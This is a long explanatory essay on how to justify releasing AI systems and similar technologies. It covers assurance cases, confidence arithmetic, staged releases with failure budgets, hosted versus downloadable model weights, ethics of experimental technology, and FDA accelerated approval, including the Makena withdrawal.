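The main weakness of the criterion is that nobody can know how many doubts remain unidentified. By Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, a case is not indefeasible if such doubts may exist. In one worked example, they identify two concerns about the experts' probability estimates, aren't sure that these are the only ones, and add a box labelled "other doubts". They are honest to include it, but no amount of evidence would let them remove it with certainty.

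*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes how some engineers score an argument by the share of identified doubts they have resolved. A team that searches for an hour and resolves both doubts it finds would look better than a team that searches for a month and resolves 38 out of 40. Two teams could search separately and compare their lists, but both may miss the same problem.

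Engineers also disagree about whether answering a doubt should increase confidence in a safety claim. According to Diemert and colleagues, some think it only returns the argument to where it was before the doubt was raised, while others think the work of finding and answering the doubt should add confidence. Mayo's idea suggests a compromise in which the search adds confidence if it probably would have found a serious problem had there been one. A list of easy objections that the developers wrote themselves adds very little.

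### Confidence in a whole safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is used to judge whether an argument is sound, but a manager may still want to know how confident to be in the argument. Steve Barrett and five colleagues tried to determine this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a February 2025 paper from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. They applied Assurance 2.0 to a template argument that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

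Part of the template deals with new kinds of AI-enabled attack, which evaluators can't test for because nobody has seen them yet. The argument is that the developer would detect any such attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and take the system offline within another day, so no attack would last more than a week. Counting its side claims, the argument has seven parts, any of which could be wrong.

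Barrett and colleagues used two methods to combine the confidence in each part of an argument. If the parts are independent, the overall confidence is their product. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, so seven parts with a 1% doubt each leave at least 93% confidence. With made-up but plausible figures for the seven parts, the product was 20% and the cautious method gave zero. Reaching 95% overall by either method would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, or about 99.9% in each part of a 50-part argument.

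They doubted that anyone could justify figures that high. Some parts of the argument depend on what people will do, such as whether executives would take a profitable product offline within a day. Others depend on events that nobody can describe in advance. The developer monitors for new attacks because it can't foresee them, but to accept the remaining doubt about the monitoring, it has to estimate the risk from those same attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggested relying more on resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm of any kind.

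The team also had no human experts to estimate probabilities, so it used a panel of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each assigned a role, that revised their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then gave seven of the template's eight defeaters a 62% to 73% probability of holding. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and the forecasting questions weren't about flaws in safety arguments.

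The arithmetic can also penalise careful arguments. Every added claim carries some doubt and lowers the total, so an argument that spells out its assumptions can score worse than one that leaves them out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to correct for this by hand, which brings back the subjective judgement that the numbers were supposed to reduce. Barrett and colleagues agree with them that the figures are useful for comparing versions of an argument or deciding what to work on next, but shouldn't be trusted as a measure of confidence in the whole argument.

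Practitioners seem to have reached a similar view. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. The most common ways of gaining confidence in a case were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. Thirteen interviewees had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and one had a positive opinion.

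### Does the person deciding understand the argument?

A safety case can be sound even if the person who approves the release doesn't understand it. Bloomfield argues in *Understanding* (2026) that this is becoming more likely because developers are under pressure to move fast and AI tools can now write convincing assurance documents. He points to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a complex system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step.

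*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that decision-makers should have to show their understanding. One of the method's two documents, an "Understanding Basis", explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision, including whether its simplifications are "true enough". For the assistant, the company might write that interactions aren't strictly independent, but that it has counted whole conversations to allow for this.

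The other document is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand the decision, how people have framed it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. For each, they have to show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. An auditor might ask the manager releasing the assistant how many records it would ruin on the first day if its failure rate were 1 in 10,000, or which evidence would still count if the assistant gained access to email. A manager who could only repeat that the assistant had passed 30,000 tests would not be ready to approve the release.

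Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that writing the documents exposed problems and led them to change the system and its safety argument. They also devised tests of understanding, but no decision-maker has taken them, so nobody knows whether they are practical or would lead to better decisions. Understanding also can't replace evidence, since a manager may understand that there have been too few safety tests of the system and still approve its release.

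### What each standard demands of continuing tests

If the company uses a probability threshold, it should fix the threshold and the prior before it sees the results. Otherwise it can nearly always find a prior that brings the probability to 95%. The choice of prior matters less as tests continue. After 300,000 clean interactions with no missed failures, all three assessors in the earlier table would be at least 95% confident in the company's claim. The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The probability will keep rising even if the assistant handles only easy requests, so the company has to check that the traffic it counts resembles the traffic it expects.

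A severity standard asks whether the monitoring would have noticed a problem. With monitor recall s, the severity of n interactions without a detected failure is

1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

For a million interactions and a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000, recall of 20% gives a severity of 0.86, and recall of 1% gives only 0.10. The company would also have to report every test run, including those it stopped early. Rerunning last week's questions on an unchanged model tests little that is new, so testers should spend most of their effort on attacks and kinds of request that could reveal failures earlier tests couldn't have caught.

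Under the indefeasibility criterion, the company needs a current list of doubts and somebody responsible for answering them. In Assurance 2.0, a credible doubt about a claim immediately removes support from that claim and every claim that depends on it, until somebody answers the doubt or consciously accepts the risk. A company may have several open doubts at once, and Barrett and colleagues (2025) suggested giving priority to those that are likely to prove correct, affect confidence most and take the least work to investigate.

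This standard can require action before any failure has occurred. Suppose a researcher publishes a new way to trick record-keeping assistants. The publication doesn't change the result of a calculation based only on clean interactions, but the company can no longer call its safety claim justified until somebody has tried the trick on its own assistant.

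## What does a standard based on continuing tests permit, and what does it forbid?

The manager must judge whether 30,000 clean tests are enough to release the record-keeping assistant. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that such a judgement is partly ethical. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

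Rudner thought this applied to all of science. He wanted to know what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists required before the first atomic bomb test, and whether they had consciously asked the question in that form.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too little for a doctor inoculating children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe once and for all will serve one of them badly. The same applies to a firm that supplies a language model to both a bank and a games studio, since they could reasonably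 make different decisions from the same test results.

Rudner had expected this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 92% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 92%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. The objection is also a practical difficulty for the company, because the probability of its claim depends heavily on the assessor's prior.

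Whoever is right about scientists, the manager can't stop at a probability, because the assistant either gets access to a customer's record or doesn't. Jeffrey gave the example of skating on a frozen lake. Someone who is 80% sure that the ice will hold can bet on it at odds of four to one, but a skater can't arrange to "fall in only part way". For choices like this, Jeffrey used the rule of picking the action with the higher expected value. If releasing the assistant gains b when the safety claim is true and loses c when it is false, and holding it back counts as zero, then release is the better choice when its probability p of being true satisfies

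p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c/(b + c)

A threshold of 95% is therefore right only if a mistaken release does 19 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If it does 999 times as much, the threshold should be 99.9%. For an assistant that only drafts changes for a clerk to approve, the harm might be no greater than the benefit, and a threshold of 50% would be enough. Assigning a value of zero to holding back a release can also be wrong, since delaying a self-driving car that is safer than human drivers leads to deaths too.

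Unlike the skater, a company can release the assistant for a small part of its traffic first.

### Accepting uncertainty at release

Koopman and Wagner (2020) wrote in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that traditional safety engineering assumes the first unit sold is safe enough for full-scale production and, recalls aside, needs no further changes to meet its safety target. They doubted that developers of self-driving cars could show this in advance. They imagined a developer that simulates 10 billion miles of driving from 100 million miles of recorded road data, then checks the simulations with 10 million miles of real tests. Even if nothing goes wrong, the data will lack many of the events that happen only once in 100 million miles.

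These gaps can add up. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, each occurring once in 100 million miles on average. The recorded data would probably miss about 370 of them, and the fleet would encounter one of the missing kinds about every 270,000 miles.

Koopman and Wagner's alternative, positive trust balance, lets a developer release a car while its safety is still uncertain, but only if the developer meets four conditions. First, it must have done as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable, and the results must give reason to expect that the car will meet its safety target. Second, the developer must follow good engineering practice, which means using established standards for the conventional software and avoiding known mistakes, such as training a model on the data meant for checking it. Third, it must collect feedback after release and fix the causes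 of problems. Fourth, it needs a safety culture, so that its staff don't use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect well-understood methods.

Positive trust balance applies to the expected failure rate. Suppose the company is 95% confident that the assistant fails once in a million interactions, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 10,000. The expected rate is about 0.6 in 100,000, which is within the company's claim and means about six ruined records on a full day. But there is still a 5% chance that the assistant will ruin 100 records a day, and a traditional standard might forbid the release for that reason. Positive trust balance could allow it if the company can quickly discover that the failure rate is the higher one, because a commitment to feedback makes up for some missing confidence. It would not allow a release with a poor expected result, even with that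 commitment.

Koopman and Wagner think accidents alone give a developer too little feedback. They say the developer should also watch for near misses and other early signs, which they call safety performance indicators, and link each one to the safety case. If near misses are much more common than accidents, the developer can learn from them before many people get hurt. The approach also allows a small pilot, but the developer must still show that it expects the car to be safe enough for the pilot.

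The proposal leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. "Practicable" testing depends partly on what the developer can afford, and Koopman and Wagner don't set a limit on the remaining chance of a bad outcome. Safety culture is also hard for an outsider to check, and developers with a poor one may well be the least likely to admit it.

### Certifying one use at a time

Another proposal breaks the release decision into smaller ones. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, suggest certifying pairs, each made up of a use and a context, and revising the list of permitted pairs as evidence comes in. A drone might have permission to deliver parcels in a suburb but not in a city centre. The evidence comes from three kinds of testing:

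- **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or a similarly controlled setting. Developers check that the parts work together as intended and build a mathematical model of the system. They have to write down, at least provisionally, the system's parts, the contexts it should work in, what counts as success in each, and which variations in its surroundings it must cope with.
- **Transitional testing** moves to real surroundings under close control, such as an industrial park with little public traffic. The aim is to find out where the system fails, so testers deliberately put it in difficult situations.
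- **Confirmatory testing** is real use within the permitted pairs, with heavy monitoring at first and less later. It measures how reliable the system is, and whether its idea of success matches that of its users.

In the early phase, the assistant could work on a copy of the customer database. In the transitional phase, it might handle real requests while a clerk approves every change and testers send in awkward cases. In the confirmatory phase, it would write directly to the records, but only for the kinds of request the company has certified. The company might then discover that the assistant is merging duplicate accounts exactly as instructed, but that many customers had opened two accounts on purpose.

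Developers can move between the phases in either direction. In an example from Bakirtzis and colleagues, a drone must land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection, but must not land on a delivery robot below. The designers don't know how likely the drone is to lose the connection or to regain it. If they assume the two probabilities are equal, they can calculate that the drone will complete its delivery without an incident at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, they return to the early phase and recalculate.

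They might then certify only places where the chance of losing the connection is at most 15%. Suburbs might qualify and cities might not, because buildings weaken the signal. To get permission for a city, the designers could fit a better radio, ask for more signal towers, or have the drone fly between rooftops where it can land safely. The rooftop plan works whatever the two probabilities are, although the drone may have to wait a very long time for the robot to move.

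Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, add that overseers must be able to restrict or revoke a permission if performance gets worse or a new risk appears. They don't think monitoring alone is enough, and call "deploy and monitor" a recipe for repeated failures. They say developers should predict where a system will fail before widening its use.

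That is the hardest part to apply to language models. The designers can learn a lot about where the drone will get into trouble from a simple grid and two probabilities. Nobody has a comparable model of how the assistant will treat a kind of customer it has never dealt with, so the company would have to rely much more on trials. The 2024 paper acknowledges that dynamic certification needs large advances in prediction and measurement, and that without them it could become a checklist that is no better than deploying and monitoring.

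### How large can each stage be?

Neither proposal says how many interactions a stage may contain, but the 3/n rule gives a limit. After n interactions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. At that rate, the next m interactions would bring 3m/n failures on average. If the company is willing to risk at most B expected failures in a stage, then

3m/n ≤ B, so m ≤ Bn/3

Suppose the company sets B at three ruined records. Each stage can then be as large as the whole clean record so far. The record grows from 30,000 interactions to 60,000, then 120,000, then 240,000, and in the fourth stage it reaches the 300,000 needed to support the company's claim. At 10,000 interactions a day, the 270,000 added interactions take 27 days.

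That assumes the company detects every failure. If its monitor catches 20% of failures, each interaction during deployment provides a fifth as much evidence, and the record grows by 20% per stage instead of doubling. The company then needs 13 stages and about 1.35 million interactions, which would take four and a half months at the same pace.

A smaller budget means smaller stages and more of them:

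| Expected failures allowed per stage | Interactions in the first stage | Stages needed with perfect detection | Stages needed with 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 71 | 347 |
| 0.001 | 10 | About 6,900 | About 34,500 |

The last row might apply to a failure so bad that the company will accept an expected total of only 0.001 failures. It can then allow just ten interactions, and would learn almost nothing from them, because even if the true rate were at the upper bound, the chance of seeing a failure would be only 0.1%. Since the company can discover the failure only by letting it happen, a stage small enough to be safe won't reveal the problem.

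Repeating the stage 6,900 times doesn't solve this problem, because the expected number of failures over all the repeats is about seven. Any limit on catastrophic failures has to cover the whole programme, so trial use can't justify accepting a catastrophic risk. The company needs other evidence, such as a design that makes the failure impossible or tests in which the failure does no real harm.

Near misses can help estimate less extreme risks. Suppose the company knows that clerks stop at least 50 bad changes for every one that ruins a record. If 30,000 interactions then produce no bad changes, the upper bound on ruined records is 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. But the company has to justify the 50 to 1 ratio, and clerks might miss most mistakes of a new kind. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the company has no data to calculate a ratio from.

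Bishop and colleagues developed a more formal version of this reasoning in 2022. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the probability of a mishap stays below an accepted level. Every period without a mishap extends the horizon, but a growing fleet also uses it up faster. The assistant likewise gets through its first 30,000 interactions in three days at the slower pace but in 43 minutes at full traffic, too little time for anyone to review the results before the next stage.

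The simple formula also assumes that each stage resembles the ones before it, which may be false if the first customers are volunteers with easy requests. Before the company counts a stage as free of failures, it has to wait long enough for any to show up. If customers usually take a month to notice a missing record, the company needs to wait at least a month after a three-day stage, or find a quicker way to check.

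### Permissions and prohibitions

A standard based on continuing tests permits the company to use the assistant before it has strong evidence for its final claim, as long as the use is limited, observed and reversible. The number of interactions and the assistant's permissions must keep the expected harm within the budget. The company must have measured how many failures its monitoring catches. Staff must be able to stop the assistant and undo most of what it has done.

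The same standard forbids a release, however good the test results are, in any of these situations:

- **The failures are irreversible at scale.** The budget can cover a few ruined records. It can't cover a single command that deletes the whole database before anybody reacts.
- **Nobody would detect the failures.** If the assistant leaks customers' details in a way that leaves no trace, recall is zero, and a million quiet days provide no evidence.
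- **There is no working rollback.** The company needs a previous version, or enough clerks, to take over the work.
- **Nobody has set withdrawal conditions in advance.**
- **The safety claim depends on future patches.**

A rollback that works in the first week may not work a year later. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) describes David Collingridge's "control dilemma". While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, society may depend on it so much that change is very hard. If the company dismisses its clerks after six good months, it can still switch the assistant off, but it will have nobody to answer the customers.

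Withdrawal conditions involve the same trade-off between errors that Rudner described. Suppose the company is about to run its first stage of 30,000 interactions. It can choose how many ruined records will make it stop:

| Stop after | Chance of stopping an assistant that fails once in 100,000 interactions | Chance of stopping one that fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 26% | 95% |
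| 2 failures | 4% | 80% |
| 3 failures | 0.4% | 58% |

If the company stops at the first failure, it will quite often withdraw an assistant that meets its claim. If it waits for the third, it will probably miss its chance to stop more than four in ten of the assistants that don't. Alternatively, it could have clerks approve every change once the assistant has failed, then switch it off after a second failure. In every case, a failure ends the clean record, so the formula for the next stage no longer applies as it stands.

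The company has to choose before the stage begins because every failure will have an explanation, such as an oddly phrased customer request or a record that was already damaged. Some of these explanations will be correct, but a manager with a launch date to meet is badly placed to judge which ones.

Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject setting low initial safety goals on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. The company can't count a patch that doesn't exist yet, because it has no test results. It can count its ability to respond if a rehearsal has shown that staff can switch the assistant off within an hour. A quick shutdown limits how many records a fault can ruin, but it doesn't lower the failure rate.

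### Hosted models and downloadable weights

These rules suit a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, much better than a model whose weights anybody can download. With downloadable weights, the developer gives up most of the controls that a staged release depends on:

| What a staged release needs | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on use | The developer can cap the number of users and requests | Nobody controls the total |
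| Observation | The developer can monitor requests and answers, though not always what happens next | The developer sees only what other people report |
| Safeguards | The developer can add or tighten them for everyone | Users can remove them or retrain the model |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop serving the model | Existing copies keep working |

A developer that publishes a model's weights can stop offering the download but can't recall the copies, so publishing is like Jeffrey's skater stepping onto the ice. In the staged-release formula, publication is one final stage with no upper limit on m. If people go on to use the model a billion times, a budget of three expected failures would require a billion clean interactions beforehand. Those interactions would test only the original model, and the most worrying uses may involve altered versions.

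A developer could host the model first and publish the weights later. The hosted period would provide good evidence about ordinary use and mistakes. It would provide much less evidence about what people can do with the model once they have removed its safeguards, because the safeguards were always in place on the developer's servers. For severe misuse, the developer would have to argue that even a modified model couldn't cause the harm, or would add little to what people can already do without it.

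The standard can still permit publishing some models. If a model's worst plausible failures are small, or mainly harm the people who chose to download it, the budget may be generous. A firm that runs downloaded weights inside its own systems can also apply the whole standard itself, with small stages, monitoring and a rollback. It has the added advantage that no supplier can change the model without telling the firm. But the firm can withdraw only its own copy, so its good record doesn't justify the original decision to publish.

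Hosting also has limits. If a hosted model explains how to carry out an attack, the developer can close the user's account but can't take back that answer, just as it can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

### The case for a fixed gate

Equal treatment is a good reason to prefer a fixed gate, with one set of tests and one pass mark for everybody. If a regulator settles every use and context separately, one of two equally safe assistants may get permission sooner because its developer has better lawyers. Bakirtzis and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that case-by-case rulemaking can produce inconsistent decisions in different sectors and raise the cost of developing AI systems. They want a systematic way to handle differences between contexts. The staged-release rule is systematic because companies with the same clean record and the same budget get the same next stage. Somebody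 still has to set the budget and decide whether the records are equally clean.

A gate also makes responsibility clear, because one person signs and answers for the decision. When a release grows over 13 stages, each manager may approve only a small step and not feel responsible for the result. The company can deal with this by naming who decides on each stage and who must stop it. That takes more paperwork than one signature, but with a fixed gate it may be no one's duty to look again after signing.

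Gradual relaxation is a more serious worry. If a company raises the acceptable failure rate by 20% at each of ten stages, the final rate is about six times the original, even though no single step looked reckless. By then the company also has customers who depend on the service and staff who would have to explain any pullback.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) deals with one form of this problem, the "practical drift" of a system away from its original safety requirements. In its example, an autonomous system uses machine-learned perception during taxiing, and a safeguard must switch the perception off if the vehicle strays too far from its intended position. The original design allows the safeguard at most two failures in ten or more operations. Later, the operators let the vehicle stray further before the safeguard acts. Under the paper's approach, they must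 still count failures against the original distance limit, because otherwise relaxing the safeguard would make its record look better. The example also shows how the estimated risk can exceed the target before anyone has seen any harm.

The assistant's company could do the same. If it decides that clerks need to check only large refunds, it should still count the small refunds that would have failed the old check. It could also let people who don't earn a bonus from wider use decide whether to allow it. The company could still relax its standard with both measures in place, but a company can also relax a fixed gate by lowering the pass mark before it tests the next model.

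A fixed gate also needs a test that predicts how the system will behave. Koopman and Wagner compare this with a human driving test, which can be short because examiners can take a lot for granted about human abilities, and because the law also requires a minimum age, supervised practice and insurance. Nobody has comparable experience with the judgement of a self-driving car or a language model. Bishop and colleagues observe that industries with demanding certification also monitor new systems and introduce them in small numbers, which makes sense only if the certificate might be wrong.

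A model must still pass a check for catastrophic failures before deployment, because trial use can't provide the evidence. If no test or argument is good enough, the standard forbids deployment.

### People who never agreed to take part

A staged release is an experiment, and the assistant's customers take part in it whether or not they know it. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people can't yet assess its benefits and risks from experience of operating it. Introducing such a technology amounts to an experiment on society, even if nobody planned one.

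Medical researchers normally ask each participant for informed consent. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed the same principle for new technology, but van de Poel thinks it doesn't transfer well. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect. If each of them had to agree, any one person could block something that benefits everybody else. The risks may also be unknown, in which case nobody has the information needed for informed consent.

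He therefore went back to four general principles of medical ethics and to three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. From these he developed 16 conditions for experimental technology:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; someone monitors the risks while protecting privacy; those in charge can and will adapt or stop the experiment; they contain risks as far as reasonably possible; they scale up deliberately; they stay flexible and avoid lock-in; the experiment doesn't undermine society's resilience |
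| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits; responsibilities are clear |
| Respecting autonomy | The people affected have information about the experiment; democratically legitimate bodies approve it; the people affected can influence how it runs and when it stops; they can withdraw |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly; the distribution of hazards and benefits is fair; harm is reversible or, failing that, there is compensation |

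Van de Poel regards these as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override. He asks for a reasonable expectation of benefit instead of a calculated balance of benefit and risk, because people don't yet know enough to do the calculation. Jeffrey's rule has the same problem, since it can't be applied without a probability and two values.

Several of the conditions are easy to apply to the assistant. The company can tell customers that it is using an AI model and let them choose a clerk instead. It can leave out people for whom a ruined record could mean a missed benefit payment or the wrong medicine. It can save the old version of every record and compensate customers if that fails. Fairness takes more thought, because the company saves the clerks' wages while its customers bear the harm when records are lost.

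The order in which people join also matters. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 when the first stage begins and 1 in 80,000 when the fourth begins. Early customers may therefore face eight times as much risk as later ones, who benefit from what the company learned. Asking for volunteers first would be fairer than starting with the customers least likely to complain, though volunteers may be less typical of everyone else.

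Other conditions are much harder to meet. Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by democratic bodies, and he recognises that a majority might impose unacceptable sacrifices on a few people. The conditions on withdrawal, vulnerable groups and fair distribution are partly meant to prevent this. But it isn't obvious which democratic body could represent everyone affected by a model used in a hundred countries.

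Some people affected by a model also can't opt out. A customer can ask for a human clerk, but a pedestrian can't avoid every street with self-driving cars, and the victim of a fraud may never learn that the fraudster used a downloaded model. Telling the public about a release doesn't give these people a choice. Whoever approves the release has to consider their interests separately, and the developer's customers can't consent on their behalf.

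## How do medicines and medical devices get approved on incomplete evidence?

People with a fatal disease may die before a long trial ends, so medicines regulators sometimes let a company sell a drug while it is still gathering the decisive evidence. They have done this for more than thirty years, long enough for researchers to see what happened to many of the drugs.

Most drugs face a stricter test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects two controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is probably the cause. *From Signal to Certainty*, an article on treatments for the lung disease COPD, puts the median cost of a pivotal trial (one that supports an approval) at about $19 million. Phase 3 trials, the last stage before approval, take about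 38 months. The FDA accepts a single trial if a second would be infeasible, as with a rare disease, or unethical because the first already showed that the drug saves lives.

### Permission before confirmation

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic. A company can get it for a drug against a serious disease by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a trial might show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, when patients want to live longer or feel better. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, the FDA applies its usual standard of evidence to the effect on the surrogate but accepts more uncertainty about whether that effect predicts the benefit.

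The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial of the broader claim. In the process described by Witten (2023) in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, the FDA could propose withdrawing the approval if that trial failed, and the company had 15 days to request a hearing. Outside experts advised at the hearing, and the FDA then made the final decision.

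The European Union has had a similar route, conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists four conditions:

- The drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far.
- The company is likely to be able to provide comprehensive data later.
- The drug meets an unmet medical need.
- Having the drug immediately does patients more good than the missing data puts at risk.

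The authorisation lists the studies the company still has to complete and their deadlines. PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, from a network of medicine-pricing authorities, says the authorisation lasts one year. The company has to apply for renewal at least six months before it expires and report its progress on those studies. The European Commission (2006), which grants these authorisations on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, also requires the package leaflet to tell patients that the authorisation is conditional.

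An American accelerated approval continues if nobody acts, while a European conditional authorisation expires. The European default is therefore closer to continuing tests, at least on paper. Use of the European route has grown. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* counts 89 conditional authorisations by the end of 2023, almost half of them from the previous four years.

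### How often confirmation came

Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years. The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years* reports that 43% improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials. Another 41% did not, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024), and the remaining 15% had no results yet.

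*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) reports that 22% were off the market by then. Excluding these and the 15% with unfinished trials, 63% remain, more than the share with a demonstrated benefit. Some drugs must therefore have gained regular approval without showing that they helped patients live longer or better. In the same research, 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval again relied on surrogate measures. A second surrogate result still doesn't test whether improving the surrogate helps the patient. Similarly, an AI developer who follows up one benchmark with another still hasn't tested whether better scores mean better results in use.

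Many trials are also slow. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. The FDA had allowed a median of 49 months for their confirmatory trials. At the end of 2020, 16 of the drugs still lacked regular approval. Trials for nine of these were unfinished, and trials for three had ended without reported results, although some of the deadlines had not yet passed. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, cites a 2023 study that found that half of all confirmatory trials were late.

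Late results tend to be bad. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 cancer indications (a drug and the condition it treats) that eventually gained regular approval. Approval took longer for those with safety concerns or little benefit at the start, and less time for those with a large benefit in confirmatory trials. In Liu's figures, 20 of the 39 uses with results (51%) showed a benefit. If delay is a bad sign, that share will probably fall when the last seven results arrive.

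Withdrawals seem to have become faster. AACR reports that, for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, the time to withdraw one without a benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have reached a 9.9-year wait by 2024. The time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

Results come no faster in Europe. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed 26 cancer medicines until March 2025. Nearly all the original studies lacked a comparison group, and the median study measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients. Ten medicines had gained standard authorisation, two had left the market and 14 were still conditional. For four of those 14, the final deadline for the missing data had passed, in one case by three years. The dates don't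 show whether the company or the regulator caused the delay, but they do show that a one-year permission can be renewed for years.

Waiting for confirmation before approving cancer drugs would also have harmed some patients. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received new cancer drugs during the early-access period. About 30,000 of them took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and fewer than half took one that extended survival. Early access still gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about five months per person treated. Three approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of that gain.

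*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that patients in ordinary care did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs it studied than on existing treatments. Three of the four researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. The study did not assign patients to treatments at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

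### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial of 463 women published in 2003, preterm birth was about a third less common with the hormone than with a placebo. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier. The FDA judged that later births were reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, and approved Makena on condition that the company complete a larger trial.

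FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) sets out the official history, and Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020), in *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*, report the trial:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2009 | The first woman enters the confirmatory trial |
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
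| 8 October 2018 | The last woman makes her final trial visit |
| 25 October 2019 | The researchers publish the results |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| 14 October 2020 | The company requests a hearing |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA agrees to hold one |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place |
| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and eight generic versions |

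The trial found almost no difference between the hormone and the placebo. Among the 1,708 women, 11.0% of those on the hormone and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. Death or serious complications affected 5.6% of babies in the hormone group and 5.0% in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Makena stayed approved for just over 12 years, and more than a third of that time came after the last trial visit. Under the rules, the FDA "may" withdraw a drug whose trial fails, so the failed trial led to a dispute over whether it should. The company agreed that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, but said the women it enrolled were at lower risk. This claim had some support, because the researchers had expected 30% of the placebo group to give birth before 35 weeks, almost three times the share that did. The company also found signs of benefit in a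 high-risk subgroup of 87 women, using a new outcome measure. FDA staff described the new analyses as exploratory, and when they repeated one of them on the 2003 trial, they didn't get the same result.

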